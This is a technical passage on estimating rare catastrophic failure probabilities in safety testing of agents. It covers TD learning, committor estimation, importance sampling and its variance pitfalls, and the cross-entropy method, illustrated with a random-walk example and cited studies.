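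Researchers tested how much the estimates vary on records from a mail-order firm with 1.72 million customers. They sorted customers into 64 states by buying history and estimated the future profit from each. With about 1.5 million transitions, the standard deviation was 5.1% of the estimated profit, and with 16 million it was still 2.9%. Even a value based on purchases, which are far more common than catastrophes, can take a lot of data to estimate.

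The journal version, *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007), uses the formulas to put confidence intervals around the estimates. Those intervals are risky to use for catastrophes. The formulas depend on the true transition probabilities, so the tester has to substitute estimated ones, and a catastrophic step missing from the log then gets an estimated variance of zero, as it does with counting. The approximation is also justified only when errors in the transition probabilities are smaller than (1−γ)/γ, where γ is the discount factor. A failure probability has no discount (γ = 1), so this limit is zero.

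### Learning one step at a time

Ordinary online TD never estimates the transition probabilities, a contrast that the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws with methods that estimate them and then solve the equations. After each step from s to s', it makes the update

h(s) ← h(s) + η(h(s') − h(s))

where the step size η is a small number such as 0.1. This needs little memory, but it spreads news of a catastrophe slowly. Suppose all the values in the walk start at zero. The first failure changes only the value of state 5. State 4 changes when the agent next steps from 4 to 5, state 3 changes some time after that, and so on down. On average it takes about 75,000 ordinary episodes before the estimate for state 1 moves above zero at all. Storing the log and going through it repeatedly would avoid the wait after the first failure, though not the wait for the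 failure itself.

TD also takes longer when the agent can wander for a long time before the episode ends. Strahan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inexact iterative numerical linear algebra for neural network-based spectral estimation*, study a closely related method that repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average value one lag time later. They show that the number of iterations it needs is proportional to the average escape time divided by the lag time.

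Strahan and colleagues give the example of a particle moving over a landscape with a deep valley between the two end regions. Most fragments that start in the valley also finish there, so they only make the values in the valley consistent with one another. Only the few fragments that leave the valley can correct the overall level, and the estimates there were still wrong after hundreds of rounds. Strahan and colleagues solved the problem by also learning the pattern that fades most slowly under the iteration, which let them correct the whole valley at once. Four rounds with this extra pattern and ten ordinary rounds then gave a good result. LSTD avoids this delay because it solves the equations directly.

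Theory for online TD gives little reassurance about tiny probabilities. Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, proves that the number of steps needed for an error of at most ε is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most

H³/(μ_min ε²) + h*

where H is 1/(1−γ), μ_min is the share of time the agent spends in its least visited state, and h* is the longest expected time to get from one state to another when the process runs backwards. Peng also proves that some environments need nearly this many. The error here is absolute, so an accuracy of 10% for the walk would require an ε of 0.0000015, and 1/ε² alone is then about 440 billion. Without discounting, H is infinite and the guarantee disappears. This does not prove that online TD must perform so badly on the walk, since the bound has to cover harder environments too, but it offers no promise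 like that of Cheng and Weare for LSTD.

### When there are too many states to list

A car or a robot has too many states to list in a table, so testers use function approximation. They fit a formula or neural network with adjustable parameters to the data, which gives a value for every state, including those the agent has never visited.

The fit can introduce a bias that more data will not remove. Suppose the tester's description of the walk merges state 1 with state 2, and state 3 with state 4. With unlimited data and equal starts, TD then gives a failure probability of 1 in 820, which is 81 times too high. Merging leaves three levels to climb instead of five, because an agent that has just arrived at 3 looks the same as one already at 4, and the step between them is left out. Counting complete episodes from state 1 would avoid this bias because it does not use the intermediate states.

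However, adding more detail can remove TD's advantage over counting. Cheikhi and Russo point out that if the description of the checkout page records which version of the web page the customer saw, TD can no longer combine data from different versions and behaves just like counting. A tester therefore wants a description that leaves out whatever is irrelevant to the danger, but may not know what that is.

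The guesses for unvisited states are harder to check. In *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories for Rare Event Dynamics*, Banushkina and Krivov (2025) distinguish estimating the committor accurately where they have data from extending it to new states. They estimated it accurately within the data from a protein-folding simulation with 146 transitions between the folded and unfolded forms. They say that extending it to new states would require exponentially more data and is usually infeasible. In a safety test, the unvisited states may well include those just before a catastrophe.

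An average error over all the data can hide such mistakes. Banushkina and Krivov describe a case where critical states are a thousandth as common as ordinary ones. A method that misclassifies just 1% of the ordinary states as critical would be wrong about ten of every eleven states it labels critical. In Strahan and colleagues' deep-valley example, a model that divided the landscape into 400 regions matched their method on average error but got the small probabilities wrong. They found the difference by measuring errors on a log-odds scale, which gives much more weight to values near 0 and 1.

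### Steering simulations towards the rare states

Several methods from 2026 steer the simulation into the rare states to collect data there. They come from molecular simulation, where the tester knows the equations of motion and can add a force to them.

Du, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, alternate between learning the committor and using it to steer the runs. A force pushes each run in the direction in which the logarithm of the estimated committor rises fastest. The runs then supply data for a better estimate, and the learning rule corrects for the force. Runs can stop after a fixed time, with the current estimate at the stopping point replacing the missing outcome, much as in TD.

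A method that learns from its own estimates could settle on a consistent but wrong answer. Du and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only the true function satisfies the equations for these shortened runs. The proof does not guarantee that a neural network will find that function, or that the early runs will include every route to the rare outcome. *Importance sampling with unbounded random stopping times* (2026) also estimates committors using control, to reduce variance while limiting the average run length.

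*Pharos*, which builds on the method of Du and colleagues, learned an accurate committor for the folding of Trp-cage with 17 to 36 times less simulation than a method using unsteered runs. Trp-cage is a small protein, and the simulated system had over 10,000 atoms. The two methods needed about the same amount of simulation for a 22-atom molecule with a much simpler transition.

A tester who has only a log cannot use these methods, and their accuracy at very small probabilities is less certain. To keep the logarithm finite, Du and colleagues replace the end values of 0 and 1 with ξ and 1 − ξ, for a small ξ. If ξ were 0.001, a 1% error in the adjusted function at the start of the walk would mean an error of about two-thirds in h(1), so ξ would have to be much smaller for a probability like the walk's. The published checks also mostly concern moderate probabilities. In one *Pharos* test on salt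 dissolved in water, independent unsteered runs gave two arrangements of the atoms probabilities of 0.79 and 0.02, and the network predicted 0.81 and 0.08. Both absolute errors are small, but the second prediction is four times the value from the unsteered runs.

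## Importance sampling: how it works and how its variance can mislead

Counting failures takes 6.6 million episodes to estimate the walk's failure probability to within about 10%. Thirteen episodes are enough if the tester raises the chance of an upward step from 0.1 to 0.9 and corrects for the change. If the tester instead raises that chance to 0.99, ten episodes usually give an estimate 30% too low, with no sign of the error in the data.

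### Weighting each failure

Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in the ordinary environment, and q(x) its probability under the proposal. The tester draws N runs from the proposal and computes

estimate = (1/N) × sum over the failing runs of p(x)/q(x)

where p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. Safe runs add nothing. To see that the estimate is unbiased, take the average contribution of one run, which is the sum over all possible failing runs of q(x) × p(x)/q(x). The q(x) cancels and leaves the sum of p(x), which is the failure probability.

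The cancellation works only where q(x) is above zero, so the proposal must be able to produce every failing run that the original process can produce. It can leave out safe runs without biasing the estimate. Suppose the tester makes the walk step upward every time. Every run then climbs straight to 6 and has a weight of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The estimate is 34% too low however many runs the tester collects, because the proposal never produces the failures that include a downward step before reaching 6.

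If the proposal steps upward with chance u, a failing run with d downward steps has d + 5 upward ones, and its weight is

(0.1/u)^(d+5) × (0.9/(1−u))^d.

With u = 0.9, each upward step multiplies the weight by 1/9 and each downward step multiplies it by 9. The factors for an upward step and a downward step cancel out, so every failing episode has the same weight, (1/9)⁵ or 1/59,049. About eight episodes in nine now fail. If 12 out of 13 fail, the estimate is 1 in 63,970, which is 4% too high. The 13 episodes take about 70 steps in total.

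### Changing only the agent's actions

In most environments nobody can write down the probability of a whole run, because it depends on how the world responds to the agent. Importance sampling often doesn't need it. Let π(a|s) be the chance that the agent's policy picks action a in state s, and q(a|s) the chance under the proposal. The probability of a run is a product over its steps, and each step contributes the chance of the action times the chance of the next state given that action. If the tester changes only the actions, the second factor is the same in p(x) and q(x), and it cancels. De Asis, Graves and Sutton (2023), in *Value-Aware Importance Weighting for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write out this cancellation, which leaves

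w = product over the steps of π(a|s)/q(a|s).

A tester can make a driving agent brake late more often without knowing how likely the car is to skid, because the tester needs only the probabilities of the agent's own choices.

This fails for an agent that always picks the same action in the same state, because the tester has no choices to alter. For such an agent, Corso and colleagues treat the environment's random events as the actions, as in the driving test with the pedestrian, and the probabilities of those events no longer cancel. They also cite earlier work showing that the variance is larger when the actions have less influence over what happens next.

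### The ideal proposal contains the answer

The best proposal would produce only failing runs, each with its original probability divided by the failure probability. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer.

The tester can build this proposal one step at a time. Let V(s) be the failure-probability function, called h(s) so far, and let Q(s,a) be the probability of failure after taking action a in state s. The ideal proposal picks actions with probability

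q*(a|s) = π(a|s) × Q(s,a)/V(s).

An action that doubles the chance of failure becomes twice as likely, and one that makes failure impossible never occurs. If the action determines the next state s', then Q(s,a) = V(s'), so each step multiplies the weight by V(s)/V(s'). Over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel and leave V(start)/V(catastrophe), which is V(start) because V is 1 at the catastrophe. If chance also affects the next state, the values do not cancel exactly and some variance remains. Corso and colleagues assume here that the action alone determines the next state.

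For the walk, the ideal probabilities of an upward step are 1 from state 1, 0.91 from state 2, 0.901 from state 3 and almost exactly 0.9 from states 4 and 5. A constant 0.9 works so well because it differs noticeably from the ideal only at state 1, where it lets some episodes end safely.

The formula requires V, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, work out how much computation that would take for a small language model. The model chooses each word or word fragment from 50,257 possibilities, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs ten choices long. The value of V before the first choice is the failure probability, which is the quantity being estimated.

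A rough guess at V can still give a good proposal. Several methods put an approximation of V into the formula and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Path-ZVA* (2018) describes one such method for highly reliable systems. In the walk, a tester might guess that each step up makes failure nine times as likely. This guess is wrong near the bottom, where V(0) is zero, but the formula turns it into the constant proposal of 0.9. The weights correct for errors in the guess, so these errors increase the variance without biasing the estimate, as long as every failing run remains possible.

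### Learning the proposal from its own runs

An adaptive scheme alternates between estimating V and using the estimate to improve the proposal. *Adaptive importance sampling on discrete Markov chains* (Baggerly, Cox and colleagues, 1999) proves that the scheme's error can shrink exponentially with the number of rounds. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (Meester, 2018) extends the result to most problems for which an ideal step-by-step proposal exists.

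These schemes wait for complete runs, which can be a problem early on. Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja (2006), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, update V after every step instead. After a step from s to s' they set

V(s) ← (1−η) V(s) + η V(s') × P(s,s')/q(s,s')

with V = 1 at the catastrophe, and then adjust the proposal at s to match. This is the TD update with the importance weight of a single step. A lower limit on each step's probability under the proposal keeps those weights from becoming enormous.

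Ahamed and colleagues tested their scheme on two queues in series, estimating the chance that the total number of waiting customers reaches N before the queues empty. For N = 12 the probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and their scheme estimated it in half a second. The older scheme got stuck when it started from the original probabilities. Because the queues emptied in almost every run of the first round, the scheme made emptying impossible in the second. The first run of the second round went on for 8.9 billion steps without the queues either emptying or reaching N customers. With a better starting proposal the older scheme also worked, and it was faster than the new one for N = 12 and N = 50. For N = 150, where the probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, the new scheme took ten minutes and the older one took 47.

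They prove much less than this. With a constant step size η, they show only that the mean squared error eventually becomes roughly proportional to η, which is not a useful guarantee for a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁹. The method also stores a value for every state. On a network of five queues, it worked with 42,505 states, but 3.2 million states needed more memory than their computer had.

### Scarce failures and uneven weights

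Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. If V is the true failure probability and r is the chance of failure under the proposal, the variance is

(V²/N) × [(1−r)/r + χ²/r].

They call (1−r)/r event scarcity, which is large when even the proposal seldom produces a failure. The other term, χ²/r, is weight dispersion, which is large when the proposal produces some kinds of failure too often and others too rarely, relative to the original process. Each failing run has a ratio, which is its share of all failures under the original process divided by its share under the proposal. χ² is the average squared difference between this ratio and 1 over the proposal's failing runs.

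The two terms can pull in opposite directions, as they do in the walk:

| Chance of an upward step | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Episodes for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (counting) | 66,429 | 0 | 6.6 million |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10.2 | 1,517 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 41 |
| 0.97 | 0.032 | 3.3 | 332 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | infinite | no number is enough |

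Above 0.9, failures under the proposal keep getting more common, but a shrinking share of them include a slip back. At 0.99, 96% of the proposal's failures are straight climbs, compared with 66% of real failures. Runs with two or more slips make up nearly 10% of real failures but only about 0.1% of the proposal's.

A method has bounded relative error if the relative standard deviation of a single run stays below a fixed limit as the failure probability goes to zero. The required number of runs then stays bounded however rare the failure is (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*). The walk with an upward chance of 0.9 has this property, so thirteen episodes are still enough if the catastrophe is at state 11 instead of 6. Many problems are too hard for this standard, so researchers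 often settle for asymptotic efficiency, which lets the number of runs grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/V.

*Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) points out that all such standards describe the true variance, but a tester has only an estimate of it from the sample.

### An infinite variance that looks like zero

With an upward chance of 0.99, each slip multiplies a failing run's weight by about 9.1 and its squared weight by about 83. A run with one more slip is about a hundredth as likely under the proposal, but there are about three times as many such runs. Each extra slip therefore multiplies the contribution to the average squared weight by 83 × 0.0099 × 3, or about 2.5, so the sum is infinite. The variance becomes infinite once the upward chance exceeds about 0.975.

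Suppose the tester runs ten episodes. There is a 60% chance that all ten climb straight to 6. Each then has a weight of 0.0000105, so their average is also 0.0000105, which is 30% below the true value of 0.0000151. Because the ten weights are identical, the sample variance and the calculated standard error are both zero.

The effective sample size is no better as a warning. It is meant to measure how many ordinary samples the weighted ones are worth, and Elvira (2018) describes it as involving a ratio of the variances of the ordinary and weighted estimates. In practice, testers usually calculate it from the observed weights, dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. Ten equal weights give ten, the highest possible score for ten samples.

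This is worse than the equivalent problem with counting. A counting estimate of zero at least looks suspicious, whereas 0.0000105 looks like a measurement.

An estimate can still be accurate when its variance is infinite. With 1,000 episodes of the same proposal, the typical error is 7 or 8%. The tester will almost certainly see some runs with one slip and probably one with two, and runs with three or more account for less than 3% of the failure probability. The infinite variance comes from extremely rare runs with huge weights, which do not appear in most trials.

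A proposal can have this defect even if it fits the failures well. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) study systems whose random inputs follow a bell curve. A bell-shaped proposal is usually fitted by matching the average and spread of the failures. Failures often cluster just past the threshold, so the fitted proposal can be so narrow that the weights grow without limit further out. Lorek and colleagues prove that the variance is finite if every component of the proposal is wide enough, with a covariance more than half the original. They warn that a finite variance can still be large, as the walk at 0.97 shows.

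### Ways of failing that leave no trace

The missing runs in the walk all fail in similar ways. The main objection to importance sampling is that it can miss an entirely different way of failing.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a single input X that follows the standard bell curve. The system fails if X is above γ or below −kγ, for some k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is the same curve centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But unless the number of runs also grows exponentially, the estimate will very probably be close to the probability that X is above γ, leaving out the failures below −kγ, while the error calculated from the sample stays modest.

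If γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the system fails above 4 or below −3. The total failure probability is about 0.0014, nearly all of it from the lower region. The tester's proposal lands there about once in 800 billion runs, so the estimate will be close to 0.00003, which is 44 times too low. More runs will make the calculated error smaller.

Ahamed and colleagues got a false result of this sort with a proposal fitted by cross-entropy. For N = 5, with 1,000 runs per round, their estimate satisfied the stopping rule, a 95% confidence interval within 0.1%, but was 22% below the true value. They knew it was wrong only because they had the exact answer.

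Yang and colleagues explain why better diagnostics on the same sample cannot solve the problem. The runs that the proposal undersamples have the largest weights and are the least likely to appear, so an estimate of χ² is least reliable when the true χ² is largest.

Bai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, argue that people worry about this too much. They consider problems with several failure regions, each with its own most likely point. They prove that, under standard conditions, a proposal aimed only at the most likely of these points gives an accurate estimate with high probability, as long as the number of runs isn't exponentially large. The true variance may be enormous, but it comes from runs that happen to land in the minor regions, and a sample of practical size almost never includes one. In the example, if k is 1.25, the neglected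 region lies below −5 and the estimate is only about 1% too low.

The damage depends on whether the tester has found the most likely way of failing. Bai and colleagues assume the tester has, and their advice is sensible when someone understands the system well enough to be sure of it. With a complicated agent, the search may have stopped at the first failure it found. Bai and colleagues still recommend the stricter variance-based standards where finding all the regions is practical.

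### What protection costs

The simplest protection is a defensive mixture, which draws some episodes from the original distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, usually sets their share, λ, between 0.1 and 0.5. For each episode, the tester chooses at random between the original distribution and the proposal, then calculates the weight using the mixture of the two. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of counting.

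In the walk, a share of 10% raises the number of episodes the good proposal needs from 13 to 25. The same share makes the variance of the 0.99 proposal finite, but that proposal would need about 29,500 episodes to reach a relative standard error of 10%, which is still far fewer than counting needs.

A failure that the proposal misses can still be hard to find with a defensive mixture. Suppose the agent also has an unsuspected fault that causes a catastrophe in one episode in 10,000, and the proposal never triggers it. With λ = 0.1, the fault appears about once in 100,000 episodes. The estimate is now unbiased, but a tester who stops after 25 episodes will almost certainly miss the fault, even though it causes most of the catastrophes.

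If the tester knows the different ways the agent can fail, it is better to use several proposals, each aimed at one of them. Corso and colleagues train several proposals and divide each run's original probability by its average probability under all of them. This provably has lower variance than dividing by the run's probability under only the proposal that produced it, but it takes more computation because the tester has to calculate every run's probability under every proposal. Arief and colleagues show that for normally distributed inputs, a mixture that covers the most likely point of every local failure region meets their efficiency standard, but finding all of these points can take a lot of computation when there are many inputs.

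Making the proposal depend on the current state can also help. *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent markov chains* gives an example in which the traditional proposal, which uses one fixed change throughout, is not asymptotically efficient. The paper argues that efficient state-dependent proposals exist in general.

Other methods replace the estimate with an upper bound. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), Arief and colleagues train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region. A poor classifier makes the region too large and the bound too high, but the bound is still valid. The guarantee requires an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that making the inputs more extreme never turns a failure into a safe outcome.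 One safe run then proves that all milder ones are safe. The assumption is plausible for loads on a bridge but not for many traffic situations, where a pedestrian who walks faster may get out of the way. The paper presents the assumption as a first step and calls for more work on such geometric conditions.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid that assumption by combining a defensive mixture with a bound that holds for any finite number of runs. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure probability is no more than

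Z + √(2S ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N−1))

where Z is the estimate, S is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and W is the largest possible weight. In their test on a car's automatic cruise control, this bound approached the truth at a rate close to 1/N, while a bound from counting approached it at about 1/√N.

When failures are very rare, it takes many episodes to make the last term small enough. If half the episodes come from the original distribution, W is 2, and for 95% confidence the term is about 17/N. For the walk, the term falls to the size of the true failure probability after 1.1 million episodes, whereas the rule of three gives a bound of that size after about 200,000 episodes without a failure. A bound that makes no assumptions has to allow for failures that the proposal has missed, and only the episodes from the original distribution can include those.

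### Why long episodes are difficult

The weight is a product over steps, so small changes compound. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two equally likely actions, and the proposal changes the odds to 60:40. If the choices don't affect whether the agent fails, the change only adds noise. The average squared weight is 1.04 after one step, 59 after 100 steps and about 5 × 10¹⁷ after 1,000.

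*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2024) gives a general upper bound on the variance that grows exponentially with episode length, and cites a lower bound that does the same under further assumptions. A good proposal can avoid this growth. For example, in the walk with an upward chance of 0.9, a failing run has the same weight however long it takes. The growth comes from changing the policy where its choices don't affect the chance of failure, so a tester should leave it unchanged there.

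One common remedy, per-decision importance sampling, multiplies each reward only by the ratios for the steps that came before it. This helps when rewards arrive throughout an episode, but it changes nothing here because a catastrophe is a single reward at the end.

Bossens and Thomas instead leave out of the weight the ratios from states where the choice of action seems to make little difference. The variance bound then grows with the number of steps in the remaining states. In the largest version of a test in which a lift carries the agent from one side to the other, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.30 to 0.003. However, the estimate is biased if the omitted ratios are related to the outcome.

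For catastrophes this bias can be severe. One of their rules omits a state if the values of its actions differ by less than a chosen threshold. At state 1 of the walk, the failure probability is 0.00015 after stepping up and zero after stepping down. A threshold of 0.001 would omit state 1, although every failure begins there. With the 0.9 proposal, the estimate would be 81 times too high on average. The threshold would have to be set relative to the failure probability, which the tester does not know.

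Another method replaces the product with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. Bossens and Thomas note that its variance grows only polynomially with episode length, but the method must estimate those visit frequencies and makes further assumptions, such as a finite number of states and a stable long-run distribution.

### Weights that trade variance for bias

Self-normalised importance sampling divides the total weight of the failing runs by the total weight of all runs, instead of by the number of runs, N. This limits the influence of very large weights. Elvira notes that the resulting bias quickly vanishes as the number of runs grows.

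The self-normalised estimate is still a poor choice for rare failures. In the walk with an upward chance of 0.9, each failing run has a weight of 1/59,049 and each safe run has a weight of 9. All thirteen episodes fail with a probability of 22%. When that happens, the self-normalised estimate is exactly 1, which means catastrophe is certain, while the ordinary estimate is 12.5% too high.

Hesterberg found the same weakness when estimating the probability of an event that has a 1% chance under a bell curve. With 40 runs, ordinary importance sampling had about 1/36 of the mean squared error of counting, but self-normalising the same runs made the error 67% larger than counting's. He also derives the best proposal for the self-normalised estimate. For a failure probability, that proposal makes half the runs fail, and his formula implies that a 10% relative standard error still takes about 400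 runs. The ordinary estimate needs only one run from its own ideal proposal.

Clipping puts an upper limit on the weights. Suppose the tester uses the walk's 0.99 proposal and reduces every weight above 0.0001 to that value. The variance becomes finite, and 121 episodes bring the estimate's standard deviation down to 10% of the true failure probability. But the estimate is 9% too low on average, and running more episodes won't correct this bias.

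De Asis and colleagues also test methods that clip the ratio at each step to at most 1. If the tester clipped the ratios this way when weighting whole runs of the walk, even the excellent 0.9 proposal would give an average 31% too low, because the ratio for a downward step could no longer rise above 1 to offset the ratio below 1 for an upward step. Their own alternative uses estimated action values to choose weights with less variance, but with only two actions it gives the ordinary weights.

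A failing run can only add to the estimate, so clipping its weight always biases the estimate downwards and understates the danger.

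## The cross-entropy method for choosing what to sample

An upward chance of 0.9 works well for the walk, but finding it took some knowledge of the walk. The cross-entropy method finds a similar value from simulated runs alone. The tester picks a family of proposals with adjustable settings, and the method searches that family for the proposal closest to the distribution of failing runs. For the walk, the family can be all walks with a constant upward chance u, which is the only setting.

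### What "closest" means

Let q*(x) be the ideal proposal, which produces only failing runs, in their original proportions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far another proposal q(x) is from this ideal:

D = sum over failing runs of q*(x) × ln(q*(x)/q(x))

D is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if q can never produce some possible failing run. For the unaltered walk, every failing run is 66,430 times as likely under the ideal proposal, so D is ln 66,430, or about 11.1. With u = 0.9, D is 0.12.

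*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies a theorem that puts the critical number of runs for importance sampling at about e^D. That number is 66,430 for counting, 1.1 for u = 0.9 and 2.0 for u = 0.99. It is small for u = 0.99 even though the variance is infinite, because a few huge weights dominate the variance, whereas D averages the logarithms of the weights and is much less sensitive to them. A small divergence is therefore a good sign, but it does not guarantee a finite variance.

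To minimise D, write ln(q*/q) as ln q* − ln q. The first part does not depend on the settings, so the tester only has to maximise the average of ln q(x) over real failures. Real failures are scarce, but importance weights can make failures from any current proposal r(x) stand in for them. The tester chooses the settings that maximise

sum over sampled failing runs of w(x) × ln q(x), with w(x) = p(x)/r(x).

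This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that each failing run counts in proportion to its weight. In the walk, a run with a upward steps and b downward steps has ln q = a ln u + b ln(1−u). Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

u = (sum of w × a) / (sum of w × (a + b)).

The new probability of an upward step, u, is the weighted share of upward steps in the failing runs. Real failures of the walk contain an average of 5.94 steps, of which 5.47 are upward and 0.47 downward. With unlimited data the fit would therefore give u = 0.921, which is below the 0.975 at which the variance becomes infinite. With this u, the estimate needs 13 episodes to reach a relative standard error of 10%.

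The value of u with the lowest variance is about 0.911, which needs 12 episodes, so the method's choice is nearly as efficient here. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, explain that testers seldom minimise the variance directly because doing so generally takes complicated numerical optimisation, while minimising the divergence gives a simple formula for many standard distributions.

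### Raising the threshold in rounds

The formula needs failing runs, and at the start there are usually none. The method gets around this by temporarily lowering the standard for what counts as a failure:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the original distribution.
2. Rank the runs by score.
3. Set an intermediate threshold at the score that a chosen fraction of the runs reached, such as the best 10%. If that many runs failed outright, use the real definition of failure.
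4. Refit the settings to the runs at or above the threshold, using their importance weights.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the threshold reaches real failure.
6. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate from it.

In their survey of safety validation, Corso and colleagues report that the fraction is often between 1% and 20%, and that testers have used the method on aircraft collision avoidance systems and self-driving cars.

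De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the steps by estimating the probability that the shortest route across a network of five roads with random lengths is longer than 2. This probability is about 1.3 in 100,000, close to the walk's failure probability. With 1,000 runs per round and a fraction of 10%, the threshold rose from 0.575 to 2 in five rounds. The fit raised the average length of one road from 0.25 to 1.69 but barely changed another, from 0.1 to 0.129, because lengthening that road does little to make the shortest route long. A final batch of 100,000 runs gave a relative error of 3%. Counting needed 100 million runs for the same accuracy and took about 2,000 times as long.

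For the walk, with the highest state reached as the score, 10,000 episodes per round and a fraction of 1%, typical results are:

| Round | Upward chance used | Threshold | Share of episodes reaching it | Refitted upward chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | state 3 | 1.1% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.42 | state 6 (catastrophe) | 6.1% | 0.92 |

In the first round, about 110 episodes reach state 3. Nearly all of them then fall back to 0, and the fit includes those downward steps, so it gives only 0.42. Even so, about 610 episodes fail in the second round, when 0.42 is used for sampling. The fit to these failures usually gives a value between 0.907 and 0.935, and with any value in that range, fewer than 20 episodes are enough for an error of 10%.

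The two rounds of search take about 50,000 steps, and the 13 episodes for the final estimate take about 70. Counting would need over eight million steps.

A larger fraction makes the search more gradual. With a fraction of 10% and unlimited data, the threshold rises by one state per round, and u goes from 0.1 to 0.36, 0.42, 0.44, 0.48 and finally 0.92.

A fit to very few runs can be badly wrong. If the tester fits u to only five typical failures, there is a 13% chance that none of them includes a downward step. The fit then gives u = 1, so no later run can step down and no later round can correct the error. The final estimate is 34% too low. De Boer and colleagues warn that a probability that reaches 0 or 1 often stays there. When they use the method for optimisation, they move each setting only part of the way to its new value, usually between 40% and 90% of the way. Moving u 70% of the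 way from 0.42 to 1 would give 0.83, which still allows downward steps.

### When there is no score

If the tester knows only whether each run failed, step 3 cannot rank the runs. In the walk, the first batch of 10,000 episodes usually contains no failures, so the tester has no failures to fit to. By the time the tester had collected 100 failures for a good fit, they could already have estimated the failure probability to within about 10% by counting.

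The method therefore depends on a graded score, and a good one can take work to design. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a general score called robustness, which measures how far a run stays from breaking a rule, such as one that forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Robustness can change abruptly, and quantities with large numerical values can dominate it. Putting the quantities on a common scale helps, but the tester needs to know their ranges, which may not be available in advance.

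### Why the estimate uses fresh runs

Discarding the runs from the fitting rounds seems wasteful, and some versions of the method keep them. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) reuses every run from its adaptive rounds in the final estimate.

The simplest way to reuse them is to weight each failure by the proposal that produced it and average over all the runs. This is unbiased if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance, but it can make a good estimate much worse. In the walk, the second round alone gives an estimate with a relative standard error of about 6%. Averaging in the first round usually halves the estimate, because that round usually contains no failure and contributes zero. If the first round contains one failure, the combined estimate is nearly four times too high.

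Averaging each run's probability over all the proposals, as a tester does when using several at once, largely fixes this problem. However, the later proposals were fitted to the earlier runs, so the usual proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies. A flexible proposal can fit the failures it has seen too closely and give those runs too high a probability, which makes their weights, and the estimate, too small. A fresh batch of runs avoids both problems.

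### Proposals that depend on the state

If each state had its own probability of moving up, the fitted walk could match the ideal proposal exactly. A system with continuous states needs a formula or neural network instead of a table. Corso and colleagues, in their 2022 work on rare events, developed two algorithms that train such a network. Both raise the threshold during training so that a fixed fraction of the runs always counts as failures.

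The first algorithm uses policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique that adjusts a policy based on complete episodes. After every 200 episodes, it updates the network to make the actions in failing episodes more likely, in proportion to each episode's importance weight. These updates carry out the weighted fit described above in small steps.

The second algorithm is value-based. It learns the probability of failure after each action from its estimates for the next state, much as TD does, and uses these values in the formula for the ideal step-by-step proposal. If the actions are continuous, it trains a policy with a bell-shaped distribution over actions to approximate that proposal. It can reuse stored steps for training.

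Corso and colleagues tested both on a controller that balances an upright pendulum for 20 time steps while random pushes disturb it. The pendulum could fall left or right. In one version, the pushes came from a set of five, and the failure probability was 2.53 in 100,000. In the other, the pushes followed a bell curve, and the failure probability was 1.96 in 100,000. They compared the algorithms with counting and with a cross-entropy method whose proposal ignored the state. They gave each method 50,000 episodes and repeated every test ten times.

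The table gives the average size of the error, relative to the true probability:

| Method | Five pushes, one proposal | Five pushes, four proposals | Continuous pushes, one proposal | Continuous pushes, two proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 99% | – | 103% | – |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 51% | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| Policy gradient | 22% | 11% | 51% | 10% |
| Value-based | 43% | 37% | 56% | 30% |

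The policy-gradient algorithm did best, and its lowest errors may be the smallest this test can measure. The "true" probabilities came from counting failures in five million episodes, which would contain only about 127 failures in one version and 98 in the other, so the probabilities are uncertain by 9 or 10%.

A defensive mixture did not help, perhaps because the original distribution almost never produced a failure. A learned baseline, which is a standard way to stabilize policy gradients, did not help either. It had to predict numbers smaller than the failure probability, which may be difficult for a neural network. Training the proposal to imitate the original distribution before the search began helped in most cases.

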